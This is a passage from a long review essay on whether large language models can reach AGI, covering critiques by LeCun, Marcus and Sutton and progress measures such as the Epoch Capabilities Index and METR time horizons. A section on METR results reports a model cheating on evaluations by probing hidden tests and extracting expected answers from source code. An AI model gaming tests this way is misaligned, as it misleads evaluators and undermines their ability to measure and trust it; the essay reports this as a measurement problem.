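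Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how errors accumulate. They gave models a dictionary assigning numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly every model got the first step right, but among those answering without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

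The models also became less accurate over successive turns. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made. LeCun's formula treats errors as independent, so in this respect it understated the problem. Using a larger model did not help.

Models that reasoned in writing before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes and could carry out many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

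Sinha and colleagues also rearranged LeCun's formula to find how many steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success. If the model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, the number is ln 0.5 / ln *p*. This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times longer feasible.

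Researchers are still working on the problem. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes models' inability to take back a token they have produced as a structural vulnerability, and proposes training them to erase and rewrite faulty segments. But the compounding argument shows only that LLMs need either very low error rates or a way to correct themselves, not that they have a fixed limit. Error rates and self-correction have both improved since LeCun first made the argument.

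In 2024 he also complained that an LLM spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. He expected systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, but with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs. Reasoning models now do more computation on harder problems by writing more tokens. He was right that models needed this ability, but so far it has not required a new design, since reasoning models are still autoregressive.

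### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple researchers released in June 2025, is the best-known experiment on the limits of reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. The other puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

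"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models with and without written reasoning, including DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and two settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model tried each size of puzzle 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. Beyond a certain size, which varied by puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

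More surprisingly, the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of tokens left. They also did no better when the researchers gave them the algorithm for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied within days that the largest puzzles required more output than the models could produce, and that some had no solution. For instance, a boat that holds three cannot get six or more pairs across the river under the puzzle's rules. The comment's acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, but this doesn't affect whether the puzzles can be solved.

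Sinha and colleagues argued instead that the models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but then made errors in carrying it out. The compounding formula shows how such errors could look like a collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi 88% of the time, a ten-disc one 36% of the time and a twelve-disc one less than 2% of the time, with no change in its ability to reason.

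These replies explain much of the result, but output limits cannot account for failures on puzzles that fit well within them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at the three-pair river crossing, which takes only 11 moves, while solving Tower of Hanoi puzzles that took 31. Slips in execution would have caused more failures on the longer puzzle. A more likely reason is that the internet has many solutions to the Tower of Hanoi and few to this river crossing. Such reliance on familiar examples is the kind of weakness Marcus complains about.

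All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before. GPT-5's 2,100 steps on the running-total task are about twice as many as a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi needs. This is evidence that execution has improved, but it is little evidence about planning, because adding numbers is easier than planning a river crossing. The study is still a useful record of what the models it tested could not do. It doesn't establish a limit for LLMs in general, because even within the study the reasoning models collapsed later than the ordinary ones.

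### Teenagers, children and cats

LeCun's other argument is about how quickly people and animals learn. Besides the teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours, he has cited a 10-year-old who learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in one attempt. Both are instances of Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers can easily play chess and do calculus but perform poorly at things people do without thinking.

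At 16 waking hours a day, the teenager has had about 100,000 hours of experience by the first lesson at 17. Counting those hours reduces the gap with the developers' billions of hours of driving data from a factor of at least 50 million to a factor of at least 10,000. A defender of current methods could add that evolution also prepared the teenager's brain, though nobody knows how to express that in hours.

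In 2024, LeCun estimated that a child takes in about fifty times as much data through sight as a language model gets from its training text. His 2025 slides put the difference at about 20%, because they assumed a tenth of the optic nerve capacity and a larger amount of text. An estimate that can change this much in eighteen months is a poor basis for claiming that text can never be enough for general intelligence.

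Learning slowly is also less of a handicap for a machine, because developers can copy what one car has learned to every other car. A billion hours is the total that 50 million teenagers would spend learning to drive at 20 hours each. The handicap is serious where data is scarce. A new employee picks up an office's unwritten habits in a few weeks from a handful of examples, and no one can supply a machine with a billion hours of such examples.

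Self-driving cars only partly support LeCun's argument. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has offered the public driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020. Its cars are at level 4, which means they drive themselves only in defined areas or conditions. That falls short of level 5, but it does not show that machine learning cannot produce a competent driver. The taxis do little to support defenders of LLMs either, because they are specialised systems built at great expense for one job. A better test of learning efficiency would be how much new data a car needs before it can drive safely in a country with unfamiliar roads and signs.

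The lack of capable household robots is stronger evidence for LeCun's view. NDTV quoted no reply that named a robot able to do what an eight-year-old does. According to the chapter on embodied systems, such as robots, in a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), nobody could yet build one with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. It also said that researchers might already have some or most of the building blocks, and that there seemed to be no intrinsic obstacles. Some researchers were already adapting LLMs to plan what a robot should do, so progress in robotics may not count for or against LLMs as clearly as LeCun suggests.

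### LeCun's alternative

LeCun's remedy is a design he calls the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). He had spent about ten years trying to teach systems about the world by having them predict missing parts of images and videos, pixel by pixel. This did not work well because much of a video cannot be predicted. If a camera pans across a room, a system might guess that there will be a wall but not the texture of the carpet.

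JEPA avoids this by ignoring such details. One network turns a complete image into a compact summary, and another summarizes a copy with parts missing. A third network, the predictor, is trained to predict the first summary from the second. To plan, a system would predict a summary of the world after each action it might take, then choose the action with the best result. Versions trained on video make much larger prediction errors when an object does something physically impossible, which suggests they have learned some basic physics.

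Yann LeCun said in May, in Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of their actions. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, disagreed with him in a debate reported by The Decoder. Brown argued that predicting tokens is a simple rule that can produce complex abilities at a large enough scale, just as evolution did by favouring organisms with more offspring. He pointed out that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers have found internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed in.

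Both could be right, since Brown's examples come from mathematics and LeCun's from the physical world. But LeCun's claim about consequences is too broad. To do well on ARC-AGI-3, Astra had to find out for itself what its actions did in each game. Those games are much simpler than a kitchen, but defenders of LeCun's position would now have to say how complex an environment must be before LLMs fail.

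### Marcus and the missing symbols

Marcus has long argued that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data. Suppose a network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which all end in 0. The network could learn to copy the other digits and always write 0 at the end, which would be right for every training example and wrong for every odd number. A program that contains the rule "output = input" avoids this problem because the rule uses a symbol that can stand for any number.

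LeCun said in 2024 that developers can train a chatbot to handle perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining questions are too varied for any training to cover. At the time, translating a few words of a question into another language could turn a good answer into nonsense.

Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He particularly wants symbolic world models, which are explicit records of what exists in an environment and how it changes. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched Astra, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that it was "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product create and use such models. He was referring to an ARC Prize Foundation analysis, which found that in one ARC-AGI-3 game Astra had worked out what each control did and had kept notes such as "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which recorded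 the level, the position of a hub and the lengths of various mechanisms.

Whether this confirms Marcus's criticism depends on where the notation came from. If OpenAI's engineers built a separate component for handling symbols, he was right both that symbols were needed and that companies would have to change course to get them. If Astra developed the notation through ordinary training, he was right only that symbols are useful. LLMs could then acquire them without a change in method, and his argument that they are on the wrong path would no longer apply.

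OpenAI has not explained how Astra works, as Marcus complained in the same post, but the second possibility seems likelier on the evidence so far. An LLM can write compact notation the way it writes anything else, and a person solving a puzzle with pencil and paper would keep similar notes. If this still counts as neurosymbolic AI, as Marcus could argue, then so does any LLM that writes and runs code, and companies have been building those for years.

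Marcus's better argument is about robustness, which he called "THE key question". Notes can look like a working model of a game without being reliable enough to act as one. Testers could change one rule halfway through and see whether the system corrects the entry for that rule and everything that depends on it. They could also increase the number of mechanisms from five to fifty. Marcus expects Astra to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. He wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on at the end of 2024.

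### Sutton and learning from experience

Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, made his case in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview. He uses AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A goal gives a system a standard for judging its actions. An LLM learns to predict what a person would say, which Sutton does not consider a goal because predicting a token changes nothing in the world. Prediction also gives the model no way to find out, during ordinary use, whether what it said was right.

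Patel objected that LLMs, when asked, can predict what will happen. Sutton agreed that they would answer, but said the answer was not a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model would not change if events turned out differently. Patel replied that models do change course within a single task, for example by abandoning a failing approach to a mathematics problem and starting again.

He also asked why reinforcement learning on top of an LLM could not supply the goals, since a model trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a system could have the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics was a special case, because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas facts about the physical world must be learned by observation.

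This concession weakens the part of his argument about goals. Laboratories now train models by trial and error on many tasks besides proofs, including writing software and operating a computer, and the reward gives the model a standard of success in each. His point about learning is harder to answer. An LLM's internal numbers stay fixed after release, so it does not learn from its conversations, at least until developers train it again. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Patel, who disagreed with much of what Sutton said, thinks Sutton's position is strongest on this point.

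*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replies that a whole system could learn continually even if the LLM itself does not. A harness can already save notes from one session and show them to the model in the next. This works well for facts. If a bookkeeper mentions that one client always pays in euros, the harness can record that in a single line. It works less well for skills that people can't put into words, such as an experienced bookkeeper's sense of which invoices look wrong.

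Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. This requires solving two problems. Networks tend to overwrite what they learned earlier when they learn something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Networks that train for a very long time can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton's group developed an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps resetting a small number of the network's least useful units so that the network can continue to learn. This addresses the second problem more directly than the first, but he says the ideas behind it make forgetting "totally curable" too, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

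The company aims to build a network with a trillion adjustable numbers that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. It has not yet built one. A convincing demonstration would give such a system and an LLM with a good note-taking harness the same unfamiliar job for several months, then compare how much each had improved.

Even if Sutton is right that continual learning is necessary, LLMs could be a useful starting point for it. Sutton disagrees. He argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI methods relying on human knowledge were repeatedly overtaken by methods that learned from experience with large amounts of computing power. He admits that researchers could start with human knowledge and then move on to learning from experience, but says that in practice they get locked into the first approach. Patel later compared LLMs to fossil fuels,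 which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. He expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then to build successors that work as Sutton envisages.

If Sutton is right, some of the other critics are wrong. He argues that building in human knowledge fails in the long run, which is a problem for Marcus if programmers have to supply the symbols and rules. LeCun says that babies learn a great deal just by watching, before they can affect anything. Sutton says that infants learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and the AAAI report similarly argues that passively watching video cannot teach a system how to act. The critics agree that LLMs are not enough, but their agreement provides less support for any particular alternative than a list of their names might suggest.

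### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

Critics often cite an AAAI survey as evidence that most experts share their doubts. In it, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey accompanied an AAAI report that 24 experienced researchers wrote between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

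Journalists often changed the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as being about scaling up large language models, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* used similar wording in its title. The original question is broader because it covers every current approach, but it is only about scaling. Both LeCun and a researcher who expected LLMs to reach AGI after one more important discovery could reasonably have answered "unlikely".

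The survey had 475 participants, just over half of them in North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that about 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies, which matters because the people who train the largest models mostly work in companies. Participants could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% chose robots and other embodied systems. If the same share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would represent about 112 people out of 147, probably with a particular interest in the subject.

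The survey shows that doubts about scaling were mainstream among academics in early 2025. Respondents answered before GPT-5 and Astra existed, so it does not measure researchers' views of the systems people argue about now. Most respondents (77%) said they would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly.

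## The case that progress is real

The most direct reply to the critics is that AGI already exists. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy and linguistics to computer science, argued this in *Nature* in February 2026. Other defenders of current research base a more modest case on measurements of how quickly AI systems are improving.

### The argument that AGI is already here

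Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Erika Johnson, who described the commentary for the University of California San Diego, writes that they do not require a system to be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or outperform people.

Chen and colleagues don't think any single test is decisive. People judge each other's intelligence by conversation and problem-solving, without examining each other's brains, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. They sort the evidence into three levels, the lowest of which is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. Other researchers at San Diego had found in March 2025 that people in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual humans. The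 expert level includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest level is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues say that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that few humans reach the third.

Some people who argue that progress is real answer objections by comparing models with people. To the objection that models confidently state falsehoods, they reply that people also have false memories and biases. They say models don't need bodies to be intelligent, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent as a result. They accept that models need far more examples than children do, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who reached the same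 level in a year.

The chess comparison only works for a skill that someone already has. If the club takes up Go, the faster learner will probably be a good opponent much sooner, and the ability to learn new tasks is part of what people mean by general intelligence. The Hawking example is also weaker than it looks, because Hawking had a body and acted in the world with technological help, as Will Conner points out in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion among philosophers. Daniel Story adds that some human cognitive tasks involve movement, so Chen and colleagues cannot exclude movement without changing their definition.

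Two other objections concern world models and goals. Chen and colleagues say that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen under different circumstances. LeCun also wants the system to use its predictions to act. A chatbot can explain what happens to a glass pushed off a table without being able to guide a robot's hand to catch it.

They accept that LLMs do not form their own goals and usually act only when a user starts a task. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers every question accurately but only when asked, and they think such an oracle would be intelligent. Conner replies that general intelligence might still require forming new goals in new situations, and that the comparison gives no reason to think otherwise.

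### The reply from Marcus and his colleagues

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus answered in *Nature*, and at greater length in an essay on Marcus's site. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* mainly argues that Chen and colleagues redefine AGI and infer intelligence from behaviour without asking what produces it.

They take the original meaning from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. They conclude that AGI requires robustness, reliable performance in new situations and autonomous pursuit of goals, and that current systems fall short on all three.

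On behaviour, they cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell whether a photograph had people in it. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but this doesn't mean they could reason about people. In a more recent experiment, humans and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, humans tended to withhold judgement while LLMs gave confident answers.

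The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the point about behaviour more generally in the Daily Nous discussion. A large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. People used to object that such a table would be larger than the visible universe, and the reply was that the example only made a conceptual point. Maudlin adds that LLMs are proof that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being so large. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen disagree about. The table example shows that good behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, but not that it is poor evidence of intelligence in a system that could not have stored all its answers.

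Chen and colleagues think a system can be generally intelligent without goals of its own, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues disagree. Test scores can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what AGI means.

Both sides also discuss reliability, where the reply is strongest. People make mistakes too, as Chen and colleagues say, but someone who knows when to say "I'm not sure" is more useful than someone who is wrong equally often and always confident. Reliability is judged by behaviour, as are robustness and success in new environments, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues need behavioural tests as much as their opponents do, only harder ones. There has been progress on at least one such measure. According to Live Science, Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra, which is a large improvement but still a poor rate.

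In their reply to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a forecast that AI would add no more than 0.66% to productivity over ten years. But Chen and colleagues had already said that profitability is not part of intelligence, and the reply also objects to defining AGI by its economic value. A small effect on productivity could be due to unreliable models or to companies that are slow to use reliable ones, so it is weak evidence for or against either side's definition.

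A person could agree with Marcus that AGI does not yet exist and still think it is much closer than it was in 2023. Supporting that view requires a measure of change over time, and the two best known are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks measure long-term progress poorly because they cover a narrow range of difficulty. Early models score near zero, and a few years later every leading model scores near 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index used 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

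Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*, the slope, is how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Epoch estimates all three together from the published scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

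This can compare two models that never took the same test. For example, suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1, and Model B, one of the models used to fix the scale, is assigned a score of 150.

| | Test X | Test Y | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not tested | 140 |
| Model B | 88% | 50% | 150 |
| Model C | not tested | 73% | 160 |

Model B scored 50% on Test Y, so the difficulty of Y equals B's ability, which is 150. B scored 88% on Test X, and ln(0.88/0.12)/0.1 ≈ 20, so X is 20 points below B's ability, at 130. A score of 73% means a model's ability is 10 points above the test's difficulty. Model A scored 73% on X, which puts it at 140, and Model C scored 73% on Y, which puts it at 160. The formula also predicts the missing scores, which are about 27% for A on Test Y and 95% for C on Test X.

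Epoch scored GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8 and GPT-5, in August 2025, at 150. Its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167. Frontier models therefore gained about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and about 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra. Three models are too few to show when the pace changed, and scores shift slightly when Epoch adds new results.

The 17-point gap between GPT-5 and Astra corresponds to different score gains on different tests. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, the original ARC puzzles, both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. By the formula, a model going from 150 to 167 would improve from about 59% to 85% on WeirdML and from about 72% to 99% on ARC-AGI.

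*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the index, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method makes no assumption about how capability changes over time, so the rise in the index comes from the scores. Google DeepMind paid for the work and two of its researchers took part, but Epoch runs the index independently.

Ho and colleagues admit that the method assumes one number can describe a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case". For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained about 81% of the variation on average. It was less accurate where companies seemed to specialise. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

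An index can rise while some abilities get worse. Live Science reported that Astra did worse than its predecessor in Artificial Analysis's tests of customer service, scientific programming in Python and reasoning across long documents. The ECI also has no score that marks human ability or AGI, so Astra's 167 puts it well ahead of GPT-5 on the index's tests but doesn't measure how far it is from either.

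### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which METR researchers released in March 2025, introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, not the time the model runs. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, then averages the times of those who succeed.

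METR gives each model the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of human time. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *s* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

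Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those figures imply that *s* is about 0.6, so the model would complete about two thirds of four-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks.

A 50% success rate is a low standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complained in May that a graph based on it does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. The fitted curve illustrates his point. It would put Opus 4.6's 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, though that figure is only an extrapolation. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

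Overall success rates also don't show how much a model's reliability varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on the model for them more than its 50% success rate suggests.

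The horizon has grown quickly. Lee (2026) puts it at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and three hours for GPT-5 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time at 131 days counting from 2023, and at 89 days counting from 2024. At these three rates, the horizon would grow about 3.3, 7 and 17 times a year, so a forecast depends heavily on which starting date the forecaster chooses.

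The ECI is consistent with this growth. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon across models. This agreement makes it less likely that either trend is an artefact of one organisation's method, although both measures favour tasks that a computer can score.

### Disputes about the human times

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and that the tasks are unrealistic because, for example, they involve no coordination and few penalize mistakes.

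METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than ordinary work. It also thinks the times it records for humans are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the background an employee would have. A two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project could do it faster.

These problems affect the measured horizons more than their rate of growth. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, and the doubling time would not change. An error that grew with task length would change it, and this is a real possibility because in January METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

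Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian's result implies that extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth in time horizons less impressive and the later growth more impressive.

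### The longest horizons and cheating

To find the upper limit of a model's abilities, METR needs tasks the model fails, and it is running out of them. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to more than 60 hours. Lee reported that METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

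Cheating makes test results harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these measurements robust. The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. The 270-hour figure is surely too high, because stealing an answer does not require the skill the task is meant to test.

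Sol's horizon was therefore uncertain by a factor of more than twenty. The overall rise since 2023 is still clear, because going from four minutes to 11.3 hours is an increase of about 170 times. But the uncertainty is too large to say confidently whether the trend sped up or slowed down in mid-2026.

### What METR found in November 2026

The first of two sets of results that METR released in November came from an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been gaining points on the company's own version of the ECI about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

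The evidence includes three unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the data from public models alone, but that this explanation doesn't hold once the internal models are included. Outsiders can't check METR's account of the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that account, and that the doubled pace applies to tasks that are easy to measure.

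The second set dealt with that limitation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. The new suite includes tasks that take people much longer than the old ones, and more tasks that require judgement. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

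The results on judgement were much weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the failures. These are only two tasks, and designing a good evaluation is hard for people too. But the results suggest that gains on checkable work have not fully carried over to judgement, as Sutskever and Marcus would expect.

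Ramez Naam made a stronger criticism the same day in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that models manage much shorter tasks there than METR-based extrapolations predict. He says the gap is widening, but he still describes growth in the length of tasks models can manage.

### What executives have claimed

At the Astra launch on 3 September, Greg Brockman said that in a few years people might look back and conclude that AGI was created "about this time". He added, "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science. He was guessing how people will later use the term. The measurements available that month were a high ECI score and strong results on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 organisers called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call it AGI.

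Alexandr Wang went further in November, after the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times, he argued that the proof is the greatest intellectual feat in history and that the discovery of the atomic bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison. He infers that AI's intellectual ability now exceeds what nearly every major field demands. Other fields still require specialised knowledge and context, he says, but "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". He thinks models will soon automate all of AI research.

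A proof exists and Lean has checked it, but Wang's ranking of intellectual achievements is an opinion, and so is his assumption that they all depend on the same raw intelligence. That assumption is much stronger than the one behind the ECI, because Wang uses a single achievement to predict success in fields where nobody has tested the model, while Epoch only uses a single number to summarise scores on tests that models have taken. METR found that models could not design a useful evaluation, which is a routine part of AI research. This is direct evidence against the idea that difficulty in mathematics can stand in for difficulty in other fields.

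Both men work for companies that benefit if people believe them, which is a reason to want independent evidence but does not make them wrong. Brockman's claim would be easier to assess if he had said beforehand what Astra had to do to count as AGI.

### What a rising trend can show

If AGI involves being able to do many kinds of task, the trends are strong evidence of progress toward it. Test preparation may well account for part of the rise, but it is hard to believe that it accounts for all of it across 41 benchmarks and a separate suite of METR tasks, some of them private. Higher scores do not address Deutsch's objection that other people set the tasks.

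Everything in these charts is compatible with the middle claim, that progress is real but the path cannot reach AGI, because progress that will eventually level off can look exponential for a long time. Suppose the present method could never get beyond a horizon of 320 hours, or eight working weeks. If growth followed the usual S-shaped curve, the S-curve would be at about 15.2 hours when a pure exponential reached 16. METR could not detect that 5% difference with confidence intervals as wide as the one for Opus 4.6. At one doubling every 131 days, the exponential would take about another year and a half to reach 320 hours, and only then would the S-curve be at half the exponential's value.

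METR makes a similar point in explaining why it does not fit such a curve. It has seen no sign of slowing, and small differences in the early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. These are good reasons not to predict a particular ceiling, but they don't show that there is none.

The two measures also leave out learning to drive in 20 hours and getting better at a job over several months, so LLMs could keep improving on both measures without acquiring what LeCun or Sutton thinks they lack. Marcus adds that METR's graph does not show what caused the improvement. He thinks much of it comes from code interpreters and other symbolic tools around the model. If so, the graph is evidence that the whole system has improved, but not necessarily the LLM inside it.

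## Whether AGI is defined well enough to measure progress toward it

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon have both risen for years, but neither scale has a point marked "AGI". Some researchers think that no scale could have one, because the term doesn't name anything definite enough to measure. If they are right, neither companies nor their critics can show whether the companies are approaching AGI.

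### Objections to the term

In early 2025, the machine learning engineer Arseny Moskvichev said in Science News, "The problem is that we don't know what we want." The article, *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, describes how the definition of AGI has narrowed. Researchers at first included physical tasks, such as making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most of them limited the definition to tasks a person could do at a computer, and later to most of the economically valuable ones. These changes made the standard easier to meet, although defenders of AI often complain that critics keep making it harder.

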